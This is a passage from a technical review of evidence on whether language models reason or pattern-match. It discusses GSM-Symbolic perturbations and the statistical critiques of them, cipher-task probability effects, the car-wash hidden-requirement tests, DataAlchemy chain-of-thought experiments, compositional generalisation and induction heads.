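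### One problem in six versions

GSM8K contains more than 8,000 school word problems that need only the four basic operations of arithmetic. It has been public since 2021, so its test questions may well have entered many models' training data. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 of these test questions into templates by replacing the names and numbers with variables, each with a range of permitted values. Further conditions keep the problems sensible, for example by requiring the answer to be a whole number. Filling each template with 50 sets of values gave 5,000 questions, or 50 versions of the same 100-question test.

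Mirzadeh and colleagues also changed the questions by removing a clause, adding one or two, or adding a statement that looks relevant but doesn't affect the answer. One of their problems is to find the cost of a 60-minute call from a phone booth, at $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that. In this list, the new numbers and the irrelevant statement are invented, but the other changes are theirs.

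- **Base version:** 10 × $0.60 + 50 × $0.50 = $31.
- **New names and numbers:** a 45-minute call costs €0.80 a minute for 12 minutes and then €0.60, so the answer is 12 × €0.80 + 33 × €0.60 = €29.40.
- **One clause fewer:** the price never drops, so the answer is 60 × $0.60 = $36.
- **One clause more:** the price drops again to $0.30 after 25 minutes, so the answer is $6 + 15 × $0.50 + 35 × $0.30 = $24.
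- **Two clauses more:** there is also a 25% discount on bills over $10, so the answer is 0.75 × $24 = $18.
- **Irrelevant statement:** the caller spent five of the 60 minutes on hold. The call still costs $31, but a model that subtracts those minutes gets $28.50.

The researchers tested 25 models. Each prompt contained eight solved problems and an instruction to reason step by step. The table gives accuracy in per cent for four of the models.

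| Questions | Phi-3.5-mini | Gemma2-9b-it | GPT-4o | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original 100 | 88.0 | 87.0 | 95.0 | 96.0 |
| New names and numbers | 82.1 | 79.1 | 94.9 | 92.7 |
| One clause fewer | 87.6 | 84.4 | 94.4 | 93.6 |
| One clause more | 64.8 | 68.1 | 93.9 | 95.4 |
| Two clauses more | 44.8 | 41.8 | 88.0 | 94.0 |
| Irrelevant statement | 22.4 | 22.3 | 63.1 | 77.4 |

Of the 25 models, 22 scored higher on the original questions than on the versions with new names and numbers. Changing the numbers lowered accuracy more than changing only the names, which made little difference. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that the models match a question to similar ones in their training data and copy the steps, and hypothesise that the models are not capable of genuine logical reasoning.

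Extra clauses lowered accuracy much further in the small models, but they also make a problem harder for anyone. The phone call problem with two extra clauses needs about twice as many calculations as the base version, so the drop alone cannot show that the longer problems were out of distribution. Training on longer problems did not remove the drop. When Mirzadeh and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-3.5 on 10,000 questions with one extra clause, its accuracy improved slightly on such questions and fell on questions with two.

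### How much of the drop is noise or harder arithmetic?

A score on 100 questions depends partly on chance. If a model answers each question correctly with probability p, independently of the others, its score has a standard deviation of √(100 · p · (1 − p)) points. For Phi-3.5-mini, with p = 0.821, the standard deviation is 3.8 points, so a score of 88 on the originals would not be surprising even if they were no easier than the altered questions. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025) raised this objection in the ICLR Blogposts article *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*. The table applies the formula to some of the reported scores, taking p from the altered questions. Chance alone produces a gap of more than two standard deviations only about one time in twenty.

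| Model and alteration | Original score | Altered score | Drop | Standard deviation | Drop in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, names and numbers | 95.0 | 94.9 | 0.1 | 2.2 | 0.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, names and numbers | 88.0 | 82.1 | 5.9 | 3.8 | 1.5 |
| Gemma2-9b-it, names and numbers | 87.0 | 79.1 | 7.9 | 4.1 | 1.9 |
| Phi-2, names and numbers | 53.0 | 41.4 | 11.6 | 4.9 | 2.4 |
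| Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.1, names and numbers | 42.0 | 30.5 | 11.5 | 4.6 | 2.5 |
| o1-preview, irrelevant statement | 96.0 | 77.4 | 18.6 | 4.2 | 4.4 |
| GPT-4o, irrelevant statement | 95.0 | 63.1 | 31.9 | 4.8 | 6.6 |

In a similar test, Ivanova and colleagues found that new names and numbers had no significant effect on 21 of the 25 models. Phi-2, Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.1 and Gemma-7b did significantly worse, and Llama3-8b did significantly better. The published table may contain an error, because it gives Gemma-7b and Llama3-8b the same scores on the altered questions as their instruction-tuned versions, although their scores on the original questions differ. Only the declines for Phi-2 and Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.1 are therefore clear.

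Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not significant under these assumptions but reject the assumptions. In their view, a model that truly understands a question should also solve every version that differs only in names, so its score should hardly vary. Gemma2-9b sometimes failed such versions of questions it had solved, which is evidence of inconsistency but doesn't show that the model does worse on new questions on average.

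The test that Ivanova and colleagues used is also rather insensitive, because it treats the original and altered questions as unrelated samples even though each altered question shares a template with an original. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) reran 20 of the open models and analysed the results with a statistical model that gives each template its own difficulty. Eight of the 20 language models showed a significant change, compared with about one expected by chance.

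Harder arithmetic may explain part of what remains. In one of the original questions, a child has 62 toys: 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals, 9 stacking rings and an unknown number of bouncy balls. The answer is 14 balls. The template allows only totals of 100 to 500 toys and between 85 and 200 balls, so it cannot produce the original question. Ivanova and colleagues estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three calculations right 82.1% of the time with the template's ranges, compared with 86.6% with ranges that include the original numbers. This 4.5-point difference is close to the model's overall drop of 5.9 points, though it comes from a single template. For Llama3-8b-instruct, the difference was only 0.8 points.

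Długosz and colleagues confirmed that the altered questions contain larger numbers across the whole dataset. They measured the numerical load of a question by adding the base-10 logarithms of its integers. The original toy question has a load of 5.1, and a version with 60 blocks, 50 animals, 40 rings and 300 toys in all has a load of 7.6. Once they accounted for this load, the effect of the alterations was no longer significant in four of the eight models. Phi-2's drop also disappeared when it wrote a short program for the calculation and a computer ran it.

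Arithmetic errors explain less of Gemma2-9b's drop. Mirzadeh and colleagues checked the equations in its answers and found 98.9% correct on the original questions and 98.3% on the altered ones. For a problem with four equations, the chance of getting all of them right would fall from 95.7% to 93.4%, so arithmetic errors would account for 2.3 points of the 7.9-point drop. The only explanation Długosz and colleagues could find for the drops in this model and in Mathstral-7B was that the models repeated patterns learned in training. Even these drops were no longer significant when the solved problems in the prompt were worded or formatted differently, so the effect seems to depend on the prompt as well as the question.

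Noise and arithmetic explain less of the drop on questions with two extra clauses. Gemma2-9b-it got 97.1% of the equations right in its answers to these questions. At that rate, even if each problem took eight equations, 79% of the answers would have no arithmetic errors, but the model scored only 41.8%. Most of its errors must have come from setting up the wrong calculation.

Mirzadeh and colleagues also took the wider spread of scores on longer problems as a sign of pattern matching. Ivanova and colleagues reply that the spread must widen as accuracy falls towards 50%, because p · (1 − p), where p is the accuracy, is largest there. For Phi-3.5-mini, this formula predicts a rise from 3.3 points on problems with one clause removed to 5.0 on problems with two added. The reported rise was larger, from 2.0 to 6.3.

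### Statements that should not matter

In the analysis by Ivanova and colleagues, adding an irrelevant statement was the only alteration that significantly lowered every model's accuracy. In one example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. In another, o1-preview had to add up a bill at current prices, which comes to $291. The question included the irrelevant detail that prices had been 10% lower the year before, and the model took 10% off.

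Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that training problems contain only the information needed to solve them. If so, using every number in a problem is a shortcut that works in training but fails when a number is irrelevant. Adding eight solved examples to the prompt did not bring the main models tested back to their usual accuracy, whether the examples were versions of the same question without the irrelevant statement or different questions with irrelevant statements. Some weaker models, however, did much better with the versions of the same question.

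The forum post *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) describes a March 2026 rerun that casts doubt on whether the statements were really irrelevant. It tested GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The original questions with irrelevant statements were not public, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new statements for 945 questions. With all of them included, accuracy fell about as much as in 2024. GPT-5.5 then judged which statements were truly irrelevant and kept only 117. It kept, for example, a bulk discount that does not apply to the quantity ordered. It rejected a remark that an item had been on sale at another price the month before, because a reader might wonder which price to use. On the 117 questions, accuracy fell by 0 to 2 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

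This rerun used an August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so the model's recovery must come from the choice of statements, not from progress in models. People usually mention a fact because it matters, so a model that takes an odd detail into account may be making a reasonable guess about what the questioner wants. In the notation used earlier, P(Y|X) is then no longer 1 for a single answer, and the official answer reflects only one reading of the question.

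This explanation fits some examples better than others. Few people would subtract the small kiwis, for example, because they are still kiwis. The filter also relied on a language model's judgement, so it may have removed statements that language models tend to misread but some people would find clear. A second judge model kept 36% of the statements instead of 12%, and the drop on the statements it kept was also indistinguishable from zero. With only 117 questions, however, the test could miss a drop of a few points. The original result still shows that a stray detail can change a model's answer, but the 2024 figures probably overstate how often the model is plainly wrong.

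### Why a text predictor should do better on common answers

School problems vary in both difficulty and familiarity, so it is hard to separate the effects of the two. Ciphers allow a cleaner comparison. In a shift cipher, the writer moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. People often use a shift of 13, called rot-13, to hide spoilers and puzzle hints on internet forums. A shift of 2 or 12 is no more complicated, but examples of it are rare.

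In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) used such tasks to test a general argument based on the premise that pretraining on next-word prediction (autoregression) affects a model's performance on every other task. They predicted that a model would be more accurate when the task is common in its training text, when the right output is probable text, and, to a lesser degree, when the input is probable. They expected this even in tasks with only one right answer, where probability should be irrelevant.

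Their reasoning about outputs uses Bayes' rule:

P(output|input) = P(input|output) · P(output) / P(input)

P(input) is the same for every candidate output, so the most probable output is the one with the largest product P(input|output) · P(output), where P(output) is the model's prior. In a cipher with a known shift, only one message could have produced the coded text, so P(input|output) is zero for every other message and the prior has no effect. But a trained network estimates P(input|output) imperfectly, so it gives wrong messages some probability, and the prior can then make it choose a common message over the correct one.

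As an example with invented numbers, suppose the hidden word is "emit" and the model's main alternative is "exit". The coded text alone gives odds of 100 to 1 for "emit" in rot-13, which the model decodes well, but only 10 to 1 in the rarer rot-12. If "exit" is 40 times as common in text, the odds for "emit" fall to 100/40 = 2.5 for rot-13 and 10/40 = 0.25 for rot-12. The table gives the resulting probability of the right answer.

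| | Rot-13 | Rot-12 |
|---|---|---|
| Both words equally common | 99% | 91% |
| Wrong word 40 times as common | 71% | 20% |

The unfamiliar cipher therefore reduces accuracy most when the right answer is also improbable. McCoy and colleagues claim only that a language model's errors should follow this pattern, not that the model performs this calculation internally.

A model has seen more examples of common tasks, and more coded versions of common words, so it should have learned both better than rare ones.

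### Common and rare ciphers

McCoy and colleagues varied the probability of sentences, starting with 100 from an online news service, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?". They replaced some words with improbable ones of the same length, which gave "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?". They then shuffled the words between the first and last to produce sentences with a very low probability. The decoding rule applies to each letter separately, so it is equally simple for all three kinds of sentence.

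The table gives GPT-4's accuracy on several tasks. The prompts asked for the answer directly, without step-by-step reasoning.

| Task | What varied | More probable case | Less probable case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding rot-13 | output sentence | 51% | 13% |
| Reversing the order of words | output sentence | 97% | 53% |
| Encoding into rot-13 | input sentence | 21% | 11% |
| Translating into Pig Latin, a word game | variant of the game | 42% | 23% |

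GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also decoded rot-13 much better than rot-2, which is about 60 times rarer in internet text. Their errors fit the argument. Given a rot-12 message that meant "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning", GPT-4 answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet". The answer is fluent English, but after the first letter it has almost nothing to do with the coded message.

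GPT-4 correctly spelled 99.9% of 1,000 test words, so ignorance of spelling does not explain the failures. The effects also appear in arithmetic. GPT-4 correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit, but it made a mistake when told to multiply by 7/5 and add 31. Here the prompt gives the rule in full and does not contradict an established one. By contrast, arithmetic in bases other than ten changes the answer to a familiar question, and a later section covers it with other redefined rules.

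Shifting one letter at a time requires no knowledge of which sentences are common, so step-by-step reasoning could in principle remove the effect. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, tested all 25 possible shifts on words from five levels of probability. Prompts that led the model through each letter improved accuracy, but it remained far from perfect.

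### The follow-up on o1

OpenAI trained o1 to reason at length before answering, which made it a stronger test. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) gave several of the same tasks to o1-preview, the version released in September 2024. On shift ciphers, its accuracy ranged from 47% for the least probable outputs to 92% for the most probable. It was much better than GPT-4 overall, but its 45-point gap was no smaller than GPT-4's 38-point gap.

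The effect of task rarity had shrunk considerably. On the original test sets, o1-preview did about as well on the rare version of each task as on the common one. But many of its scores were close to 100%, so the tests may have been too easy to reveal a difference. McCoy and colleagues therefore made two of them harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1-preview sorted the list more accurately into alphabetical order than into reverse order. As in the "emit" example, it decoded rot-13 and rot-12 about equally well when the output was highly probable, but did worse on rot-12 when the output was less probable.

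The length of the model's reasoning is further evidence. OpenAI did not show the reasoning, but it reported how many tokens (words or word fragments) the model had produced. The model used more tokens when the right output was improbable. When it formed acronyms from the second letters of words, its accuracy was 99.9%, compared with 100% for first letters, but its reasoning was far longer. A reasoning model may therefore need more tokens to reach the right answer on an unfamiliar task, which accuracy alone does not reveal.

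These results show that training a model to reason can greatly reduce the penalty for a rare task while a preference for probable outputs remains. They come from a 2024 model and do not show how large the gap is in the reasoning models of 2026. A later section covers a Stanford retest of other old failures on newer models.

### Walk or drive to the car wash?

A question that spread on social media in February 2026 also tests whether models follow a familiar cue when the facts of the case contradict it. Someone who wants to wash a car asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The original post showed replies from four chat assistants, and all four advised walking, although the car has to be there. A short distance is a good reason to walk for most errands, but relying on it is a shortcut that fails when the errand requires the car.

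Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, measured how distance affected the answers of seven open models. For distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, they calculated

s = log P("walk") − log P("drive"),

which is positive when the model prefers walking. They compared the car wash with a trip to a coffee shop, where distance should decide the answer. A model that understood the car-wash question would prefer driving at every distance. In all seven models, however, the preference for walking fell with distance in much the same way for both destinations:

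s(car wash) ≈ s(coffee shop) + δ.

The need for the car lowered each model's score by a roughly constant amount, ranging from 2.0 to 10.1 across models. As in the review example, the two pieces of evidence add up, and the larger one determines the answer. Six of the models recommended walking at 100 metres and switched to driving only between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The exception, GPT-OSS-120B, was right at every distance, mainly because it had little tendency to recommend walking anywhere. Its score for a coffee shop 10 metres away was only +0.9, so a shift of about −2.5 was enough to change its answer to driving. The method required an immediate answer, and the models might have done better with time to reason.

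If the answer to every question in a test is "drive", a model that always prefers driving gets full marks. The non-entailed half of HANS has the same weakness. Li and colleagues therefore wrote 100 pairs of everyday questions in which the two versions differ by a small edit, such as changing a couch to a lamp, which a person can carry. One version has a hidden requirement that rules out the easy option, which is fine in the other. They gave the pairs to ten models with default reasoning settings. The table shows how often some of these models chose the more cautious option, such as driving.

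| Model | Requirement applies (cautious option right) | Requirement removed (cautious option wrong) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 88 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 17% | 83 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 82 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 61 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 41 points |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 87 points |

The human figures somewhat overstate people's accuracy, because the researchers kept only questions on which the raters largely agreed. Most of the models rarely missed a requirement and more often applied one that no longer held. The exception was questions like the car wash, where an object has to be at the destination. When such a requirement applied, the ten models chose the right option 73% of the time on average, compared with at least 92% for every other kind of requirement. The average was 46% when the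 question was whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car.

Models score much lower on a harsher test. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,145 requests that cannot succeed, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, and added numbers that suggest a calculation. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, pointed out the problem and declined to calculate in 54.8% of cases. GPT-5.5 did so in 45.5%, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, the best model in the table above, in 14.4%. Li and colleagues offered a choice between two options, while Wu and colleagues required the model to challenge the request unprompted. Wu and colleagues also selected questions on which a strong model had failed, so their figures do not estimate how often such errors happen in ordinary use.

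In many of the failures, the models had the knowledge they needed. GLM-5.1 noticed the obstacle but went ahead with the task in 44.0% of cases, and declined in 27.1%. Models could often explain the obstacle when Wu and colleagues asked about it without the surrounding task.

Results on the original question also depend heavily on the accompanying instructions. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the question twenty times under each of six settings. With no other instructions, the model never recommended driving. It did so in 30% of trials when the prompt included details about the user, such as where the car was parked, and in 85% when it was told to set out the situation, task, action and result before answering. With all the additions combined, it recommended driving every time. In a follow-up on Claude Sonnet 4.6, *Prompt Complexity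 Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), the model answered correctly in all 100 trials when given only the same four-part instructions. When they were placed inside two longer prompts of the kind used in commercial products, it answered correctly in 0 of 20 trials with one and 6 of 20 with the other.

Both studies used only this one question, so a prompt that simply encouraged driving would have scored just as well. That explanation is less likely for the follow-up, where all 100 successful answers also mentioned that the car had to be there. But Li and colleagues found little general benefit when they tried three kinds of reasoning instructions with four models on their paired questions. Only one of the 12 combinations significantly improved a model's ability to tell the two versions apart, and the gain was 4 points. Asking GPT-5.4 to list the necessary conditions first barely changed its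 accuracy when the hidden requirement applied, and made it 5 points more likely to apply the requirement when it was absent.

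## Small models trained from scratch, where the training data are fully known

Outsiders can only guess how many rot-12 messages or altered school problems were in a commercial model's training data, so some researchers train small models on data they generate themselves. Zhao, Tan and colleagues did this with an artificial task called DataAlchemy in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025). They found that a model's chain of thought, the intermediate steps it writes before its answer, mostly does not carry over to problems unlike those in training. Other experiments with small models have found wide generalisation, and much of the difference in results seems to come from how varied the training data were.

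### Two operations on strings of letters

Each DataAlchemy problem is a short string of letters followed by symbols for the operations to perform. F1 moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet (rot-13), and F2 moves the first letter to the end. In the problem "APPL F1 F2", F1 turns APPL into NCCY, and F2 turns NCCY into CCYN. The training data contain the problem, the intermediate string with the operation still to come (NCCY F2), and the answer. An output counts as an exact match only if the whole chain is right.

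| Condition | Operations in training | Operations in the test | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| In distribution | same as in the test | F1 F1, for example | 100% |
| New composition | F1 F1, F1 F2, F2 F1 | F2 F2 | 0.01% |
| One unseen operation | F1 F1 | F1 F2 | 0% |
| Only unseen operations | F1 F1 | F2 F2 | 0% |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning is "a brittle mirage" outside the training distribution. The last two rows are poor evidence for this, because F2 never occurs in their training data. The examples therefore don't show that F2 means moving the first letter to the end, rather than reversing the string or deleting a letter. No training method could reliably find the right meaning from them, and neither could a person.

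A test with unseen letters has a similar problem. A model trained on strings of the letters A to M failed on strings of N to Z. A model trained from scratch starts with no knowledge of alphabetical order, so to it F1 is a table of 26 unrelated substitutions, and it can't work out the missing entries from the others. However, exact match also fell to zero when the test strings put familiar letters in new orders, and that failure is harder to attribute to the test's design.

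The new composition is a fairer test too, since both operations appear in its training data.

### Right steps with wrong answers

In the new-composition test, the model got the intermediate step right every time but the final answer right only 0.01% of the time. Zhao and colleagues explain that the model copies the most similar chain from its training. In one of their examples, a model trained only on F1 F2 received "HUSP F1 F1". It correctly wrote UHFC as the first step, but then gave the remaining operation as F2 instead of F1 and applied F2 correctly to get HFCU.

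This error is understandable because, in the training data for the new-composition test, F1 always came second when F2 came first. The second symbol therefore added no information after F2, and a model could take the shortcut of ignoring it without making any training errors.

The shortcut also accounts for the 0.01%. A model that always performs F1 after F2 answers F2 F2 correctly only when the two operations have the same effect. Both turn ANAN into NANA, for example. This kind of match occurs for 26 of the 456,976 possible four-letter strings, or 0.006%. Zhao and colleagues also attribute the few correct answers to such coincidences.

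The opposite mismatch occurred when a model trained only on F1 F2 was asked to apply F2 and then F1. It got every answer right but every intermediate step wrong. For APPL, the step should be PPLA, but a model that still performs F1 first writes NCCY. Both lead to CCYN, because the order of these two operations doesn't matter. Zhao and colleagues call such reasoning unfaithful. It doesn't follow the instructions, but the written step does lead to the model's answer.

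They then added a third operation, F3, which reverses the string, so that order matters. A model trained only on F2 F3 got every step and every answer wrong on F3 F2. When the training data included three of the four combinations of F2 and F3, exact match on the missing combination was 6.7% when it was F2 F2 and 9.2% when it was F3 F3. Always performing the wrong second operation would give the right answer for 3.8% of strings by chance, so the models generalised only a little, if at all.

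### Changes of length and format

Zhao and colleagues trained a model only on four-letter strings, and it scored 0% on strings of two, three, five and six letters. Given "IGLLQ F1 F2", it answered TYYV instead of TYYDV, keeping to four letters. When every training string has four letters, "move the first letter to the end" and "move the first letter to fourth place" give the same result, so the training data fit both rules. Accuracy on other lengths improved when the researchers grouped the training text in a way that exposed the model to a range of lengths. Models also did well on tasks with the numbers of operations covered in training and failed on tasks with other numbers.

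To test changes of format, the researchers inserted, deleted or replaced symbols in the prompt. Accuracy fell steadily as they altered more symbols, and inserting an unknown symbol reduced it the most. Some of these edits change more than the format. Deleting a letter also shortens the string, and deleting an operation symbol changes the question.

### A bound that can't explain the results

Fine-tuning with a share of only about 0.00015 of unseen data repaired the failures on new operations, letting a model generalise quickly to the new combination. That is about 69 examples if the share is of all four-letter strings. Zhao and colleagues describe such fine-tuning as a patch that slightly widens the training distribution. But a model that can handle hundreds of thousands of strings after seeing a few dozen has learned a rule for the new combination, even if it needs further examples for the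 next one.

Their theoretical argument uses total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one set of examples. The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. If B is the maximum loss, n the number of training examples and TV the distance between the training and test distributions, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

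test risk ≤ average training loss + 2B · TV + B · √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

The loss cannot exceed B, so the bound gives no information once TV is above one half. The factor of 2 is unnecessary for a loss between 0 and B, but without it the bound would still give no information when TV is 1. The last term also holds only for a model chosen independently of the training sample, which a trained model is not.

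The distance is 1 in all three shifted conditions of the main test, because none of the test problems occurs in training. It is also 1 for both five-letter and six-letter strings if the training strings all have four letters. The bound therefore can't explain why some shifts do more damage than others. It also can't explain the recovery, because the distance falls only from 1 to 0.99985 if 0.015% of the training data come from the test distribution.

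An upper bound on the loss limits how badly a model can do, but it cannot show that the model must do badly. A model that had learned to perform each operation in turn would have no loss on F2 F2, and the bound would still hold. Zhao and colleagues also present a theorem in which the chance of success falls exponentially as a problem becomes more novel. The proof assumes that each new element multiplies the chance of success by a factor below 1, which is the decline the theorem is meant to explain.

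Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, prove a bound that depends on single steps instead of whole problems. For a chain of T steps with k tokens each,

risk on the whole task ≤ (B · k / ln 2) · (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T),

where Rᵢ is the average loss on step i when all the earlier steps are right. The whole problem can be completely new as long as each step is familiar. For example, if each of ten steps goes wrong 0.1% of the time after correct earlier steps, the chain goes wrong at most 1% of the time.

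The argument holds only if the text at each step contains everything the next step needs. In experiments on strings of symbols, Liang and colleagues found that models trained with intermediate steps generalised from short chains to longer, unseen ones, and that keeping explicit track of the current state was crucial. The DataAlchemy model failed to track the state correctly in the HUSP example, because it wrote down the wrong remaining operation.

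### From small models to large ones

Goedecke argues in the blog post *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?* that little can be learned about commercial reasoning models from DataAlchemy. He objects that a model with about 600,000 parameters is too small to reason, and that applying fixed operations is computation rather than reasoning. In his view, reasoning means choosing between approaches and changing course, which reasoning models often do after a word such as "wait". He also points out that the paper doesn't compare models with people, who often reason badly outside their own fields.

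The objection about model size is now much weaker, because the models trained from scratch in the current version of the paper range from 62,000 to 3 billion parameters and all fail in similar ways. Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned two pretrained models on DataAlchemy problems. The table gives exact match in per cent.

| Test | LLaMA3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| In distribution (two operations) | 100 | 100 |
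| New composition | 8.52 | 0.01 |
| Unseen operations, one or both | 0 | 0 |
| One operation | 0 | 0 |
| Three operations | 0 | 0.26 |
| Noise level of 5% in the prompt | 32.30 | 9.96 |
| Noise level of 30% in the prompt | 1.09 | 0.22 |

However, fine-tuning took 24,000 steps of 128 examples each, or about 3 million examples of one narrow kind of problem. Despite their pretraining, these models learned a shortcut in fine-tuning, much as OLMo-2 learned to rely on sentence templates. The results do not show how the same models would perform without this fine-tuning and with a prompt that explained F1 and F2 in words, which would be closer to ordinary use.

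The tests have no human comparison. Nobody could interpret an unseen F2, but most people who had learned F1 and F2 would presumably guess that "F2 F2" means performing F2 twice. The failure on new compositions is therefore a real weakness, at least in models trained on so few combinations.

### Learning to combine operations

Ramesh, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers*, also trained models from scratch on combinations of simple functions, but with more varied results. Their models generalised from small amounts of training data to exponentially many new combinations, especially when they wrote out intermediate results. But they failed on some combinations when the training data favoured certain orders of functions. The absence of F2 F2 from DataAlchemy's training data is an extreme case of this bias.

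More recent studies test whether a model that knows each operation also needs practice in combining them. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) concludes that it does, and that this practice helps models handle longer, unseen combinations. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on single operations barely improved accuracy on long chains of operations, while training on chains improved accuracy on both single operations and long chains.

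In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning on problems with three to five parts greatly improved accuracy on them if the earlier fine-tuning had included two-part problems. Without the two-part problems, accuracy did not improve, even though the model had the individual skills. The paper cites another group's finding that reinforcement learning could teach a model to combine skills it already had, so the need for earlier examples may depend on the task.

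Training on combined problems alone may not be enough either. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), Llama-3.2-1B scored 10.46% on a zero-shot test after ordinary fine-tuning on combined problems, and 36.93% after learning the single skills first and then practising combinations of them through reinforcement learning.

### How varied the training tasks must be

Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, measured the variety needed for a simpler kind of problem, in which a transformer has to infer a rule from examples in its prompt. Each example pairs a list of ten random numbers, x, with an output

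y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀x₁₀.

The ten weights define the task and stay the same within a prompt, but change from one prompt to the next. After up to 49 complete pairs, the model must predict y for a new x. If x had two numbers instead of ten, the pairs (1, 2) → −1 and (3, 1) → −3 would imply weights of −1 and 0, so the answer for (2, 5) would be −2.

The squares of the weights add up to 1, so each task is a point on a sphere. Goddard and colleagues trained each model only on tasks within an angle φ of a fixed point, then tested it on tasks all over the sphere. If the fixed point is (1, 0, …, 0) and φ is 120°, w₁ lies between −0.5 and 1 in training, but it is −1 at the opposite point of the sphere.

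They trained 12 models, with φ ranging from 15° to 180°. Below about 120°, the models did well only on tasks from the region they had trained on. From about 120° upwards, they did about equally well everywhere. Adding noise to the outputs raised the threshold to about 135°. Changing the number of layers or inputs made little difference.

With ten weights, the region within the 120° threshold covers 94% of the sphere, so the models had to generalise to only the remaining 6%. With three weights, it covers 75%.

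Still, the training data did not strictly justify generalising to the rest. The ideal statistical estimator for the training distribution excludes all weights outside the training region. At φ = 120°, its estimate for the task at the opposite point would be at best 60° away, giving a mean squared error of 1, no better than answering 0 every time. Goddard and colleagues attribute the transformers' better results to their failure to fit this ideal solution. However, models trained on a narrow region needed fewer examples within that region than ordinary least squares, the standard method for fitting linear rules.

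The number of training tasks mattered as well as their spread. Among 480 further models, each trained on between 4 and 2,048 tasks, those trained on few tasks mostly memorised them. Those trained on many similar tasks generalised only within the region those tasks came from, and those trained on many widely spread tasks generalised to the whole sphere.

This is a covariate shift, because the way the examples in the prompt determine the right answer does not change. Goddard and colleagues cite other work in which transformers failed when the distribution of inputs changed, when the relation between inputs and outputs changed, or when the test tasks were perpendicular to the training tasks. They suggest that a lack of variety in training may have caused the failure with new inputs. The 120° figure applies to linear rules and has no direct equivalent in DataAlchemy, but three combinations of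 two operations offer very little variety.

### Composition through induction heads

Song, Xu and Zhong (2024), in *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition*, examined the internals of a small transformer to see how it applies a rule to unfamiliar data. The model had to continue a repeated passage, so after "… A B C … A B", for example, it should predict C. In training, the repeated passages had 10 to 19 tokens and some tokens were much more common than others. In the out-of-distribution test, the passages had 25 tokens and all tokens were equally common.

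A two-layer transformer learned in two phases. It first learned which tokens were common, which reduced its error only on familiar data. After about 2,000 training steps, its error suddenly fell on both familiar and unfamiliar data. A one-layer transformer never reached the second phase.

The two layers contain attention heads, components that look back at earlier positions in the text and copy information from them. They divide the work as follows:

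1. The head in the first layer looks one position back and records which token it finds. At C, it records that the preceding token was B.
2. The head in the second layer starts from the current token, the second B, and searches for a position that records B as its preceding token. It finds C and copies it as the prediction.

The second kind of head is called an induction head. Neither head depends on the particular tokens or the length of the passage, so together they also work on sequences unlike those in training.

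The mathematics is short. Let u be the list of numbers that represents the current token, and v the one for the preceding token recorded at an earlier position. The first layer multiplies v by a matrix W_OV when it records it. The second layer uses a matrix W_QK to compare the two, and the strength of the match is

uᵀ · W_QK · W_OV · v.

When the model learned the rule, the product W_QK · W_OV became roughly λI plus noise, where I is the identity matrix, which leaves any list of numbers unchanged. The match strength is then about λ · uᵀv, which tends to be largest when u and v represent the same token, whichever token that is.

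Variety in the training data mattered here too. When Song and colleagues drew the repeated passages from a fixed pool of fewer than about 740, the model did not learn the rule within 20,000 steps. With small pools, it could memorise the passages instead of learning the rule.

Song and colleagues then looked for the same mechanism in pretrained language models by switching off the 50 heads that behaved most like induction heads. In one task, the prompt gave examples of objects and their categories, such as sports or animals. Switching off the heads had little effect when the categories had their usual names. When arbitrary symbols replaced the names, the model had to infer their meaning from the prompt, and switching off these heads reduced accuracy much more than switching off 50 random heads. They suggest that the models can rely on memorised facts for ordinary prompts but need induction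 heads for unfamiliar ones.

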